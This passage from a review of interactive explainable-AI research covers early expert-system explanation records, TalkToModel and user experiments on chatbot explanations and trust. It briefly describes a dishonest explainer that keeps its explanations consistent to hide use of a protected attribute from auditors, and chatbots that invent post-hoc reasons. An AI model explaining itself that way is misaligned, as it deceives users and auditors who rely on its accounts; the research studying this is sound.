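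The project's first remedy was a design record, which stores how each recommendation follows from general principles. Paris illustrates it with the Program Enhancement Advisor, a prototype that suggested improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion was to replace the command *setq* with *setf*. The Advisor derived this from a principle (to improve some quality of a program, apply changes that improve that quality) and a fact (*setf* has more general uses, which makes programs easier to maintain), whereas a conventional expert system would have contained only the rule. Because the Advisor stored the derivation, it could show users the reasons for the suggestion. Paris admits that some programmers will disagree about *setf*, and argues that they especially need to see the reasoning.

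The second remedy was to record how the system composed each explanation. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe a system that stored the goals of an explanation, the plans for achieving them and any assumptions it made along the way. Moore and Paris built a text planner on the same principle, and Rosenblum and Moore (1993), in *Participating in Instructional Dialogues*, explain how it worked:

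1. The system turns the user's question into a goal, for example that the user should understand why an action was a poor choice.
2. It searches a library for strategies that could achieve this goal and picks one.
3. The strategy sets smaller goals, and the system repeats the search for each of them until every goal corresponds to a simple act, such as informing or recommending.
4. The system shows the text and saves the whole plan.

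Suppose the bank's chatbot worked this way and had saved the following plan (the details are invented):

- **Main goal:** the applicant understands why the model refused her.
  - **Reason 1:** her debts are too high. Support: they come to 45% of her income, and the limit is 40%.
  - **Reason 2:** she is too new in her job. Support: she has been there for one year.

If she now types "why?", the chatbot can look for a statement it has not yet supported well. It has given a limit for the debts but not for the job, so it can answer that the bank looks for two years in the job. If she types "I don't understand", it can return to the goal that failed and choose another strategy from the library, such as describing a similar applicant whom the model approved.

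The chatbot could still misinterpret her question, since she may have been asking about the debt limit. Moore and Swartout (1990), in *Pointing*, proposed letting users point at the part of the text they want to ask about, which avoids many of these ambiguities. This method also relies on the stored plan, because the system needs a record of what the selected words were for.

Chatbots built on language models usually receive the earlier messages as plain text. They are good at working out what "why?" refers to, and developers don't have to write a library of strategies for them. But the text doesn't record why the system included each sentence, so a chatbot that explains its earlier answer may be making up the reasons afterwards.

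### Reusing an earlier explanation

A record can also save the user from reading the same explanation twice. Moore observed in *Indexing and Exploiting a Discourse History to Generate Context-Sensitive Explanations* that human tutors, unlike computer-based teaching systems, often refer to their previous explanations. Rosenblum and Moore tried to reproduce this habit in SHERLOCK, a program that trained technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics.

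The researchers began by studying 24 sessions in which students worked with SHERLOCK but put their questions to a human tutor. After each exercise, SHERLOCK replayed the student's steps and marked each one as good or as something that could be improved. In one session, a student tested pin 28 of a circuit card and asked why this was not a good step. The tutor wrote a paragraph explaining that the main data signals were more likely to be faulty than the secondary ones, so the student should test the main ones first. When the student asked about pin 36 soon afterwards, the tutor answered in one sentence, giving the same advice "for the same reasons given when you tested pin 28".

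The short answer also showed the student that both mistakes were of the same kind. Such an answer works only if the student can remember the first explanation or look it up. This was probably easy here, because tutor and student communicated by passing a pad of paper back and forth.

To write such an answer, a program has to find the right earlier explanation to refer to. Rosenblum and Moore's program compared the faults in the student's steps. The test of pin 36 had two faults: the student had not finished testing a main signal, and had tested a secondary signal before the main one. The earlier test of pin 28 had both faults, while an earlier test of pin 38 had only the first. The program therefore chose pin 28 and retrieved the plan of the explanation given for that test. That plan matched the new one except for the pin number, and both pins carried secondary signals on the same card, so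 a brief reference was enough.

Because the program compares the student's steps as well as the tutor's words, it can also find an earlier mistake that the tutor chose not to mention but that has since become relevant.

Rosenblum and Moore tested the search on eight sessions, with 154 student actions and 22 opportunities to build on an earlier explanation. The program found the same earlier situations that the tutors had used, plus three that a tutor had not used but that their expert agreed would have been helpful. This is a good result for the search, although the expert already knew what the program had suggested. Writing the new explanation was harder, and their method handled only a few examples. They designed the facility so that they could switch it off to test whether it helped students, but in 1993 they had not yet run that test.

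### From a question to an operation on the model

The early systems explained rules that people had written. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a dialogue system for models that learn from data. TalkToModel answers typed questions about any model that classifies the rows of a table, such as patients or loan applicants. It works in three steps:

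1. **Translation.** A language model turns the question into a short command. "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes *filter age greater than 35 and topk 3*. The software rules out any word that would break the grammar of the command language.
2. **Execution.** TalkToModel runs the command on the data and the model. In this example, it selects the people over 35 and ranks the features that matter most to their predictions. Other commands change a value and recompute the prediction, generate counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes.
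3. **Response.** The results go into templates. Slack and colleagues chose templates because a language model writing freely might invent results.

Two further commands, *previous filter* and *previous operation*, handle follow-up questions. In a sample conversation about a diabetes prediction model, a user asks about patients older than 30, and TalkToModel answers that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them. The user later asks which two features matter most "for these people". *Previous filter* searches back for the last group mentioned and finds the patients over 30. If the last question also used *previous filter*, the search continues back until it reaches an actual group. *Previous operation* searches for the last operation in the same way when a question leaves out what the user wants to know, such as "What if they were twenty years older?"

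This rule is simple and predictable, but it can pick the wrong group. A user who asks about patients over 30, then about patients under 23, and then about "them" gets an answer about the younger group, even if she meant the older one. She may notice the mistake because TalkToModel restates the group in its answers (for example, "For data with age greater than 30.0"). The code released by Slack and colleagues also lets users save and share results and conversations.

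Translating questions into commands was the weakest step. Slack and colleagues collected rephrased questions about three datasets and counted how often the system's command exactly matched the correct one. With the best language model they tried, the match rate was 64% to 77%, depending on the dataset. It fell to 24% to 51% for combinations of commands the model had not seen in training. When a question is mistranslated, the user can get a correct answer to something she didn't ask. The models were small by today's standards, and current ones would probably do much better.

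### TalkToModel against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues also compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard, where users click through tabs and menus to get similar information. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level knowledge of it. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with the dashboard, with "could not determine" as an option.

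| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: gave an answer | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct when they answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Healthcare workers: correct out of all questions | 49% | 79% |
| Machine-learning group: gave an answer | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct when they answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Machine-learning group: correct out of all questions | 46% | 94% |

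Participants took a median of 76 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, as did 7 of the 13 people in the other group. One person in that group preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without the system's help.

The differences are large, but the test measured how well people could find information. A participant could type a typical question into TalkToModel, such as how many people the model wrongly predicted to have diabetes, and copy the number it returned. Participants could answer even the what-if questions without understanding the model, because TalkToModel calculated the new prediction. They never had to predict an output without help, as they would in a forward simulation test.

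The questions also did little to test the value of dialogue history, because each one named the patient or group it was about and participants could answer all ten without a follow-up. Much of the dashboard's disadvantage came from its menus. Two questions about the most important features for one patient accounted for 47% of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard, because answering them required several steps, including finding the right tab, selecting the patient and sorting the features. The comparison is good evidence that typing a question can be easier than searching a dashboard, but evidence that dialogue improves understanding has to come from other experiments.

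### When a later answer defeats an earlier one

A user who asks about several cases may get explanations that seem to contradict each other. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) analyse this problem in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, using the example of a model that sorts inputs into class 0 or class 1 based on two numbers, *f* and *g*.

The user first tries *f* = 5 and *g* = 0. The model outputs class 1, and the explanation is "*f* > 0 gives class 1". She then tries *f* = 20 and *g* = 5. Since 20 is greater than 0, she expects class 1 again. Instead, the model outputs class 0, with the explanation "*f* > 10 and *g* > 3 gives class 0".

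If both explanations are strict rules, they conflict, because they put the second input in both classes. But she can also read the first as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Every input that meets the second rule's conditions also meets the first rule's condition, but not the other way round. The second rule is therefore more specific, and it takes precedence wherever both apply.

Paulino-Passos and Toni write *E* ⊨ (*x*, *y*) when an explanation *E* commits the system to output *y* for input *x*. With *E*₀ and *E*₁ for the two explanations and *x*₁ for the second input, the example becomes

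*E*₀ ⊨ (*x*₁, 1), but (*E*₀, *E*₁) ⊨ (*x*₁, 0)

and the two explanations together no longer support (*x*₁, 1). In classical logic, a new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Reasoning in which it can is called non-monotonic.

Our loan applicant is in the same position. She has learned that debts above 40% of income lead to refusal. Suppose she asks about a colleague with the same debts who has been in his job for three years, and the explanation is "debts above 40% and at least two years in the job gives approval". If she treats this as an exception to her first rule, she knows the whole model. She would predict all 20 cases correctly in the invented test from the first section, compared with 14 using her first rule alone.

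An explainer that ignores earlier inputs and outputs computes each explanation from the current case alone, so it cannot point out that the colleague's approval is an exception to the rule the user saw for her own application. If she doesn't work this out herself, she may keep relying on the first rule, or decide that the system contradicts itself and stop trusting it. An explainer with access to the history could add, "This is an exception to what I told you about your own application."

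However, a history can help a dishonest explainer. Paulino-Passos and Toni cite Le Merrer and Trédan, who argued in 2020 that an explanation of a single decision can always hide the use of a protected attribute, such as ethnicity. An auditor can try to catch this by asking about many cases and looking for contradictions. A system that records its earlier explanations can avoid contradicting them, so consistent explanations are not necessarily true.

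Designers also have to decide whether old explanations may change. Paulino-Passos and Toni call an explainer "interaction-stable" if its explanation for an earlier case never changes as the conversation continues. Explainers that ignore history have this property automatically, so an overly broad first rule stays as it was. Replacing the rule would correct the error, but the applicant might have already acted on the old version and would need proof of what it was. Attaching a dated correction to the old text would correct the error and preserve that proof.

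Another property, cautious monotonicity, requires that if a new case turns out as the user expected, she should not have to give up her other expectations. Suppose *f* = 20 and *g* = 5 had given class 1 after all, as she expected, with the explanation that when *f* > 10, a positive *g* gives class 1 and any other *g* gives class 0. She would then have to give up her expectation that *f* = 20 and *g* = −10 also gives class 1. Paulino-Passos and Toni suspect that such reversals could make users uncomfortable, but they have no data on this. The reversal may even be desirable, since it corrects a mistake before she acts on it.

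### When an explanation cites the user's own words

The formal account treats history as a list of inputs and outputs. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) take a broader view, arguing that timing, tone, pacing and conversational history are part of an explanation because they affect how people interpret it. They want researchers to study the whole exchange in which a user asks, interrupts, asks again and gets a clarification, not just one answer.

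They illustrate their argument with three scenarios adapted from earlier research, but the scenarios are not evidence for it. In one, a 72-year-old woman asks her health app what problem it had found. It replies with a block of clinical figures, although it has weeks of conversations that show how she communicates. She doesn't understand the answer and never mentions the problem to her doctor. In another, a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, an AI tutor gives her the same explanation of how to isolate *x*, although she is confused about which term to isolate first.

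The algebra scenario raises the same problem that Rosenblum and Moore worked on in 1993, but their short reference to an earlier explanation would not solve it. "For the same reasons as before" doesn't help someone who didn't understand the reasons. The tutor would need to detect that its explanation had failed and try a different one, which the stored plans of early expert systems were meant to make possible.

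In Mathur and Desai's third scenario, which contains their most important warning, a man planning a weekend trip tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, has a small budget and is bringing a child. The assistant recommends a destination. When he asks why, it says it prioritised family-friendly parks because he had mentioned the child and the outdoors. The answer sounds convincing because it quotes him correctly, but he cannot tell whether his remarks influenced the recommendation or the assistant used them afterwards to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

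A record of the conversation shows that he made the remarks, but not whether they influenced the recommendation. A developer could test this by deleting the remark about the child and generating the recommendation many times. If the same parks came up just as often, the remark probably made little difference. The developer would also have to delete the remarks in combination, since a preference for the outdoors might be enough by itself to make the system recommend those parks.

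TalkToModel is less exposed to this problem. When one of its answers refers to "data with age greater than 30.0", the system has applied that filter. It can still translate the question wrongly, and its feature rankings are only estimates of what the model relies on. When a travel assistant writes freely, there is no guarantee that its references to earlier exchanges describe what the system did, and a more personal explanation may simply make its users more trusting.

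### What a record costs

Rosenblum and Moore found that explanation plans were large and piled up quickly, so searching all of them for every new question took a lot of computation. Their comparison of student actions served as an index, so the program only had to open the few plans that looked relevant. Any method that searches only part of the record can miss relevant information. If the bank's chatbot retrieves only the messages about debts, it may overlook the one in which the applicant said she was about to change jobs.

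Records also go out of date. *X-SYS*, the proposed architecture for explanation systems, describes a practitioner who compares cases but cannot trace which version of a model produced the problematic results. The consequences can be worse for a user who acts on an old explanation. Suppose the bank lowers its debt limit from 40% to 35%, but the applicant's saved chat still shows the old figure. She pays off her credit card, which brings her debts down to 38%, and the model rejects her again. *X-SYS* recommends storing enough information to reconstruct the model, data and settings behind each explanation. The bank could then identify every chat that mentions the old limit, but it would still have to warn the people who had relied on that figure.

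The third drawback is the loss of privacy. An applicant who explores what-if questions may reveal things she would never put on the application form, such as that she expects to lose her job or is planning to have a child. *X-SYS* calls for controls on who can see sensitive data, with full access for developers who are fixing faults and a more limited view for ordinary users. It also calls for audit logs, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. A complete log helps an auditor reconstruct what the bank told the applicant, but it also preserves everything she disclosed. Access controls limit who can read this information, but not how long the bank keeps it.

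## Experiments comparing dialogue with fixed explanations

The TalkToModel experiment mainly tested how well people could look up facts about a model. Six other experiments tested understanding more directly. In four of them, people who could ask questions did better than people with a fixed explanation. The fifth found no difference, and in the sixth, people using a chatbot built on GPT-4 did worse than people using a dashboard. In several of these, the people without a chat also had less information, which explains some of the disagreement between the results.

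### Follow-up questions about an image classifier

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) had human experts pose as an explanation chatbot to find out whether a good one would be worth building. The 120 participants, students and staff at a university in Singapore, thought they were typing to an automatic system.

Participants first saw explanations of how neural networks had recognised animals in photos. Some saw heatmaps made with a method called Grad-CAM, and others saw outlines around the most important patches, made with another method, LIME. For each of five photos, they compared three networks that gave the same answer for different reasons, and picked the one they expected to be most accurate on new photos. Guessing would be right a third of the time. A network that recognises a Siamese cat by its head and body, for example, is likely to be more accurate on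 new photos than one that relies partly on the background.

Half the participants then discussed an example with an expert in a chat box next to the explanation. The others saw the same page with a 15-minute timer instead of the chat box, because the chats lasted 15 minutes on average. Everyone then retook the test.

| Best network chosen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
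| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

With both methods, people who had a conversation gained 12 percentage points more than people who read, or about 0.6 more photos out of five. Their self-rated understanding rose by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.2 for the readers.

The transcripts suggest that talking helped because an expert could correct misunderstandings. Several people thought that a heatmap showed the animals' body heat, and one asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" An expert could correct this in one message, while the readers had only the original text, which hadn't prevented the mistake. But a designer who knows about the mistake can add a sentence to the page, so this benefit may not require a conversation.

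The test also measured a narrow kind of understanding. The researchers had picked photos for which the better networks had more sensible explanations, so people could score well by choosing whichever network had based its output on the animal. They did not have to predict a network's output for a new photo.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the experts with a chatbot called EMCEE, which answers free-form questions about an explanation. To build it, they trained a general model, LLaVA-1.5, on conversations it had generated itself, after a second model removed answers that looked false. Sixty new participants took the same kind of test before and after chatting with EMCEE, chatting with the original LLaVA-1.5, or reading for 15 minutes, which was again the average length of the chats. The averages below cover four explanation methods.

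| | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network chosen, before | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Best network chosen, after | 47% | 54% | 67% |
| Self-rated understanding, before (out of 7) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Self-rated understanding, after (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Sampled answers rated factually correct | – | 72% | 83% |

Both chatbots allowed follow-up questions, so EMCEE's larger gain suggests that the quality of the answers matters a good deal. Three annotators rated 30 answers from each chatbot and found EMCEE's easier to understand when the question was about the explanation on screen.

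People who chatted with LLaVA-1.5 felt that they understood much more afterwards, but their scores improved on average by less than half a photo out of five. More than a quarter of the sampled answers contained errors. Each group had only 20 people, five for each explanation method, so the results for any single method are very uncertain.

### The same answers on a page and in a chat

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared a dialogue with a written report that contained the same answers about a model. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. The dialogue group clicked on prepared questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window that kept the earlier exchanges on screen.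 The other group got all the answers at once in the report.

The test was forward simulation. Participants first classified a set of people using only their own intuition. After the learning phase, they predicted how the model would classify the same people, with no explanations to consult. The groups started at about the same level, but the dialogue group did significantly better at the end. The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time. (The reported p-value of 0.004 fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still significant.)

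The dialogue group's understanding improved, but participants did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. In the image experiments, people had noticed their improvement and sometimes overestimated it.

One weakness is that the researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who failed attention checks or finished too fast, and anyone who justified a final prediction by "work life balance", a made-up attribute that had no influence on the model. This last rule removed people for misunderstanding the model, even though the test was meant to measure how well people understood it. If one format led to that mistake more often than the other, the rule would have biased the comparison.

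The chat also delivered the answers one at a time, so the gain may have come from receiving the information in smaller parts. Comparing the chat with a report whose sections open one by one would test whether people need a conversational format.

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The best learners asked more questions, especially about the effect of changing a single attribute, and typically began by asking which attributes mattered most. Yet both sets of people rated the answers about changing one attribute as the least useful. Asking users which explanations they like may therefore be a poor way to decide which ones to offer.

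*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for a chatbot. The researchers asked 42 people to predict how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Everyone could see a model's prediction and charts of how the weather, the time of day and other factors contributed to it.

The researchers had deliberately trained the model on very little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130. The charts showed some of the resulting faults, such as predicting more rentals at high wind speeds. Someone who noticed this could beat the model by entering a lower number for a windy day.

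One group could question a chatbot that had access to the model, and the other had written questions and answers on the topics the chatbot was designed to cover. Everyone practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They then made predictions for new cases and answered multiple-choice questions about the model, without feedback, the chatbot or the written answers.

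| | Written answers | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals (model alone: 120.6) | 97.9 | 100.7 |
| Questions about the model correct (chance: 20%) | 47% | 50% |
| Regions with large model errors identified (chance: 17%) | 31% | 34% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Both groups beat the model, but this doesn't show that either form of help worked, because every participant got help. Feedback on 16 cases may have been enough to beat the model, and most people know without studying a chart that fewer people cycle in a strong wind. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group without help in the full study.

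Their data are too limited to support their claim that a much larger sample would probably not change the result. For the questions about the model, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with the chatbot to 15 points better, so a useful benefit remains possible.

### Chatbots and overreliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on how people use an AI's advice after asking about it. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each one, they made a first decision, saw the AI's verdict, then made a final decision. The AI was right about seven of the ten.

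A control group saw verdicts without explanations. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation on separate tabs. People chose which tabs to open, so this was not strictly a fixed explanation. The other three groups each had a chatbot that offered the same five kinds. With the first chatbot, people pressed buttons to ask prepared questions. The second also steered them towards the features they had used in their own first decision. The third used GPT-4 and let them type anything.

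| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Steering chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first decision when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

When people were initially right and the AI was wrong, those given no explanations kept their answer more than half the time. Those using the GPT-4 chatbot did so about one time in nine, significantly less often than those using the dashboard. The extra time did not significantly improve accuracy, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

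The dashboard group and the first two chatbot groups did not differ significantly in self-reported or objective understanding, and the GPT-4 group scored significantly worse than all three on the objective measure. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard.

That measure can give a low score to someone who understands the model. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers compared these with the features that mattered most to the model. A loan officer who knows that the model relies on credit history but bases her own decision on income would score low. Still, people in the GPT-4 group agreed with the AI's verdicts as often as people in the other groups, so they seem to have accepted its conclusions without giving the same features the most weight.

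The evidence about GPT-4 is weaker than the rest. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so its members may have differed from the other participants. The overreliance figures also depend on only three wrong verdicts.

### Learning what an explanation cannot show

People can read a chart correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Explanation Navigator* examines this problem with a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. In interviews, all nine participants looked at curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one factor changed, and concluded that the factor with the steepest curve had affected the current score most.

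A steep curve for a feature does not mean that the feature explains an applicant's current score. Suppose an applicant pays her bills on time about as often as most people. Her curve for on-time payment may be steep, because paying more reliably would raise her score a lot. But her current record is ordinary, so it does little to explain why her score is lower than average.

Showing the nine participants several charts at once did not reliably correct such mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart. One person even took the apparent agreement between two charts as proof that a wrong reading was right. The researchers therefore designed a chatbot, the Navigator, that works in four steps:

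1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the chart on screen can answer the question, using a prepared description of each chart's purpose and limits.
3. If the chart can't answer it, the chatbot explains why.
4. It then shows a second explanation that can.

The original chart stays on screen beside the new one, so the user can compare them.

An online experiment with 316 people tested two kinds of chart, each with three levels of help, for six conditions in total. One chart showed how much each factor had contributed to an applicant's score, and the other showed the curves. For each chart, one group got the chart with a short note, another could also use a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

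Everyone then answered ten questions about the charts of two new applicants, with no chatbot available. The charts contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| "Cannot tell" questions answered correctly | Chart only | Chatbot explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
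| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the full Navigator, scores also rose on the four answerable questions, by about 13 percentage points for each kind of chart. A general suspicion of charts alone would not explain both gains, because someone who always chose "cannot tell" would get all six unanswerable questions right but the four answerable ones wrong.

The groups with a chatbot had other advantages over the chart-only groups. They spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10. They also read instructions to find out what the chart could and could not show, with sample questions much like those in the test. We therefore can't attribute the whole gain to conversation.

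The difference between the two chatbots is easier to interpret because both groups read the instructions, spent about the same time (15.7 and 16.2 minutes) and asked about the same number of questions (11.4 and 12.1). The main difference between the groups was the second explanation, which raised scores by 16 points for the contribution chart and 26 for the curves. A written page with both explanations and a list of their limits might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test one.

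People whose chatbot explained only the limits of the contribution chart understood the chart better than people who saw only the chart, but they rated it as less detailed.

### Why the results conflict

The six experiments tested different skills, such as choosing a network with a sensible heatmap, predicting a model's verdict and recognising the limits of a chart. Some of the conflict between their results may come from these differences. The comparisons also differed in what the groups could learn and how long they took.

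| Experiment | Did the comparison group have the same information? | Time (comparison group and dialogue group) | Test result with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and Li | No | About equal | Better |
| *Conversational Explanations* | No | About equal | Better, mainly with EMCEE |
| *Explanation Navigator* | No | 10 and 16 minutes | Better |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Yes | Median of 26 minutes overall | Better |
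| Kruschel and colleagues | Roughly | Average of 74 minutes overall | No clear difference |
| He and colleagues | Roughly | 34 and 45–62 minutes | No clear difference, or worse with GPT-4 |

This pattern best fits the idea that dialogue helps by giving people extra information. Dialogue helped in all three experiments where it gave people answers that the other group lacked, but in only one of the three where both groups could get much the same answers. The gain from the Navigator's second explanation also supports this idea, since both groups in that comparison had a chatbot.

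The income experiment is the exception, because the report contained every answer available in the chat. Choosing questions may have made people think harder about the answers, or single answers may have been easier to absorb than a full report. The dialogue group may also have spent longer learning, but this can't be checked because the paper gives only one completion time for all participants.

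Extra time alone is a less convincing explanation. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost twice as long as those who used the dashboard and learned less by the researchers' measure. In the image experiments, the readers had 15 minutes, as long as the average chat took. But they had probably learned all they could from a single page well before then, so they may have spent less time learning than the people who chatted.

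Fluent answers may also lead users to trust an AI when they shouldn't. He and colleagues explain the overreliance with GPT-4 in roughly this way, suggesting that more natural conversation strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth. However, the GPT-4 group reported slightly less trust than the people with the dashboard or the simpler chatbots, though the difference was not significant. Tiredness is another possible cause of the overreliance, since these participants spent an hour on ten applications and may have stopped arguing with the AI. To test the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts at the same length, one in polished prose and the other in plain templates.

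In the image experiments, trust in the explanations rose by about 0.8 points out of 7 after a conversation with an expert and 0.9 after one with EMCEE. Extra trust could do little harm because the researchers had chosen examples with reasonable explanations, but this also means the results don't show whether a conversation would help people notice a bad one.

The last possible reason is that many users ask few useful questions. Kruschel and colleagues report that users made only modest use of the help offered, and suggest this as one reason the chatbot made no difference. The Navigator's users had to ask a minimum number of questions and were given a list of examples. They mostly asked about things their chart could not show, which gave the chatbot many chances to correct them.

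The question patterns in the income experiment also suggest that good questions help people learn, but they don't prove it. People who are more curious or better at the task may both ask better questions and learn more. Suggesting questions doesn't guarantee learning either, since the GPT-4 chatbot suggested five on every loan application. An experiment could settle this by giving some users a random set of questions and others the sequence that the best learners chose, which started with the most important attributes and then changed them one at a time.

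### The effect of a record

None of these six experiments varied only whether people could reread the dialogue or only whether the system remembered earlier messages, so they do not show whether dialogue history itself improves understanding.

Comparing a chat with a fixed explanation can't show whether being able to reread earlier answers helps users understand an AI system, because users can reread the fixed explanation too. In the income experiment, one group could look back at earlier answers in the chat window and the other could look back at the report. The other experiments used chat boxes or panels, which normally keep earlier messages on screen, and none of them compared people who reread the messages with people who couldn't.

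The final tests in the income, bike and credit-limit experiments also don't show how much a record helps someone who can still consult it, because the researchers first took the dialogue away from everyone who had it. These tests are a good way to find out what people remember.

The Navigator comes closest to testing the system's use of context, because its answers depend on which chart the user is looking at. But both versions of the chatbot took the chart into account, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that context. Using the current chart is also different from using the user's earlier questions.

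To isolate the effect of a visible chat history, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot and hide each exchange from one group as soon as the next begins. The chatbot would still receive the whole conversation in both groups, so only the users' ability to reread it would differ.

The effect of system memory is harder to isolate. If the chatbot receives only the latest message, our loan applicant has to repeat details such as the credit card, which makes the conversation longer but might help her remember them. Researchers would need to report the number of messages and the time taken along with the test scores, because memory could save users effort without improving what they learn.

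Both experiments would also need two tests, one with the conversation available and one without it. If the applicant relies on the record instead of learning the rule, it could help her answer questions while she has it open but leave her remembering less.

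## Experiments on what users carry over from earlier explanations

When an explanation is no longer on screen, users rely on what they remember of it and on the impression it left. That impression depends partly on which cases came first. Suppose the loan officer reviews 20 of the model's verdicts, five of which are wrong. If the first ten are all correct, she may decide the model is reliable and hardly check the rest. If the five mistakes come first, she may distrust the model all day. The early cases then anchor her judgment, much as a single piece of advice can when someone sees it before thinking about a case.

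To test for an order effect, researchers randomly assign people to groups and show each group the same items in a different order. Everyone sees the same evidence, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the order. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early items have more influence and a recency effect when late ones do.

### Strengths first or weaknesses first

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave students a tool for searching 30 cooking videos. The students had to check whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They searched for an action, an object and a place, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

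The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four of the rules exposed its strengths, four exposed its weaknesses, and the ninth checked whether students were paying attention. Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 began with the strengths and 53 with the weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments used for an answer, what the model had detected in them and its confidence.

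The paper reports effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of an outcome's variation that order accounts for after setting aside the other factors. The last column gives these effects converted to standard deviations.

| Outcome | Students who saw weaknesses first | Partial eta squared | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the rules | Fewer | 0.058 | 0.50 |
| Estimated accuracy where the tool was strong | Too low | 0.056 | 0.49 |
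| Confidence in those estimates | Lower | 0.036 | 0.39 |
| Estimated accuracy where the tool was weak | No significant difference | – | – |
| Predictions of the tool's output | No significant difference | – | – |

Seeing the tool's weaknesses first therefore helped students with the task but made them underrate its strengths. Nourani and colleagues think early successes led the other group to rely on the tool too much.

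The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence on errors. Students who saw weaknesses first reported using the explanations less, but the analysis treated three ratings from each of 54 students as if from separate people, which makes a significant result easier to get. Order made no significant difference to the number of searches or the time taken. Tiredness could also have contributed, because students who saw strengths first reached the tool's weaknesses at the end of a 20-minute task. The paper doesn't separately report their errors on those last rules.

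The prediction test comes closest to measuring objective understanding. Students looked at 12 still images and predicted whether the tool would match each one to a given search. They got about 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and neither order nor explanations made a significant difference. Explanations did make them more confident in their predictions, especially if they had seen weaknesses first. The explanations seem to have made these students somewhat less cautious without improving their understanding of how the tool behaved.

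First impressions may also last longer in people who know the subject. Nourani and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, people familiar with the subject trusted a system less after a bad start, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of its output. A loan officer might therefore be slower than an applicant to regain trust in a system.

### Mistakes early or late in a correction task

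Some AI systems ask users to correct the system's explanations so that developers can improve the model. These corrections could be less reliable if they depend on the order in which users see the explanations. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested for this order effect in two experiments with 713 people in total, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*.

In the first experiment, 359 people saw 40 blurred photos, each containing a face. A box supposedly marked the area that had led an image classifier to detect the face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, and in all three groups 60% of its boxes were correct overall. In one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. In another it fell from 80% to 40%, and in the third it stayed at 60%.

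The researchers measured accuracy as the overlap between a person's final box and the face, and agreement as the overlap between that final box and the classifier's box. Both range from 0 to 1.

| | Most mistakes early | Mistakes spread evenly | Most mistakes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photos | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy photos | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, hard photos | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
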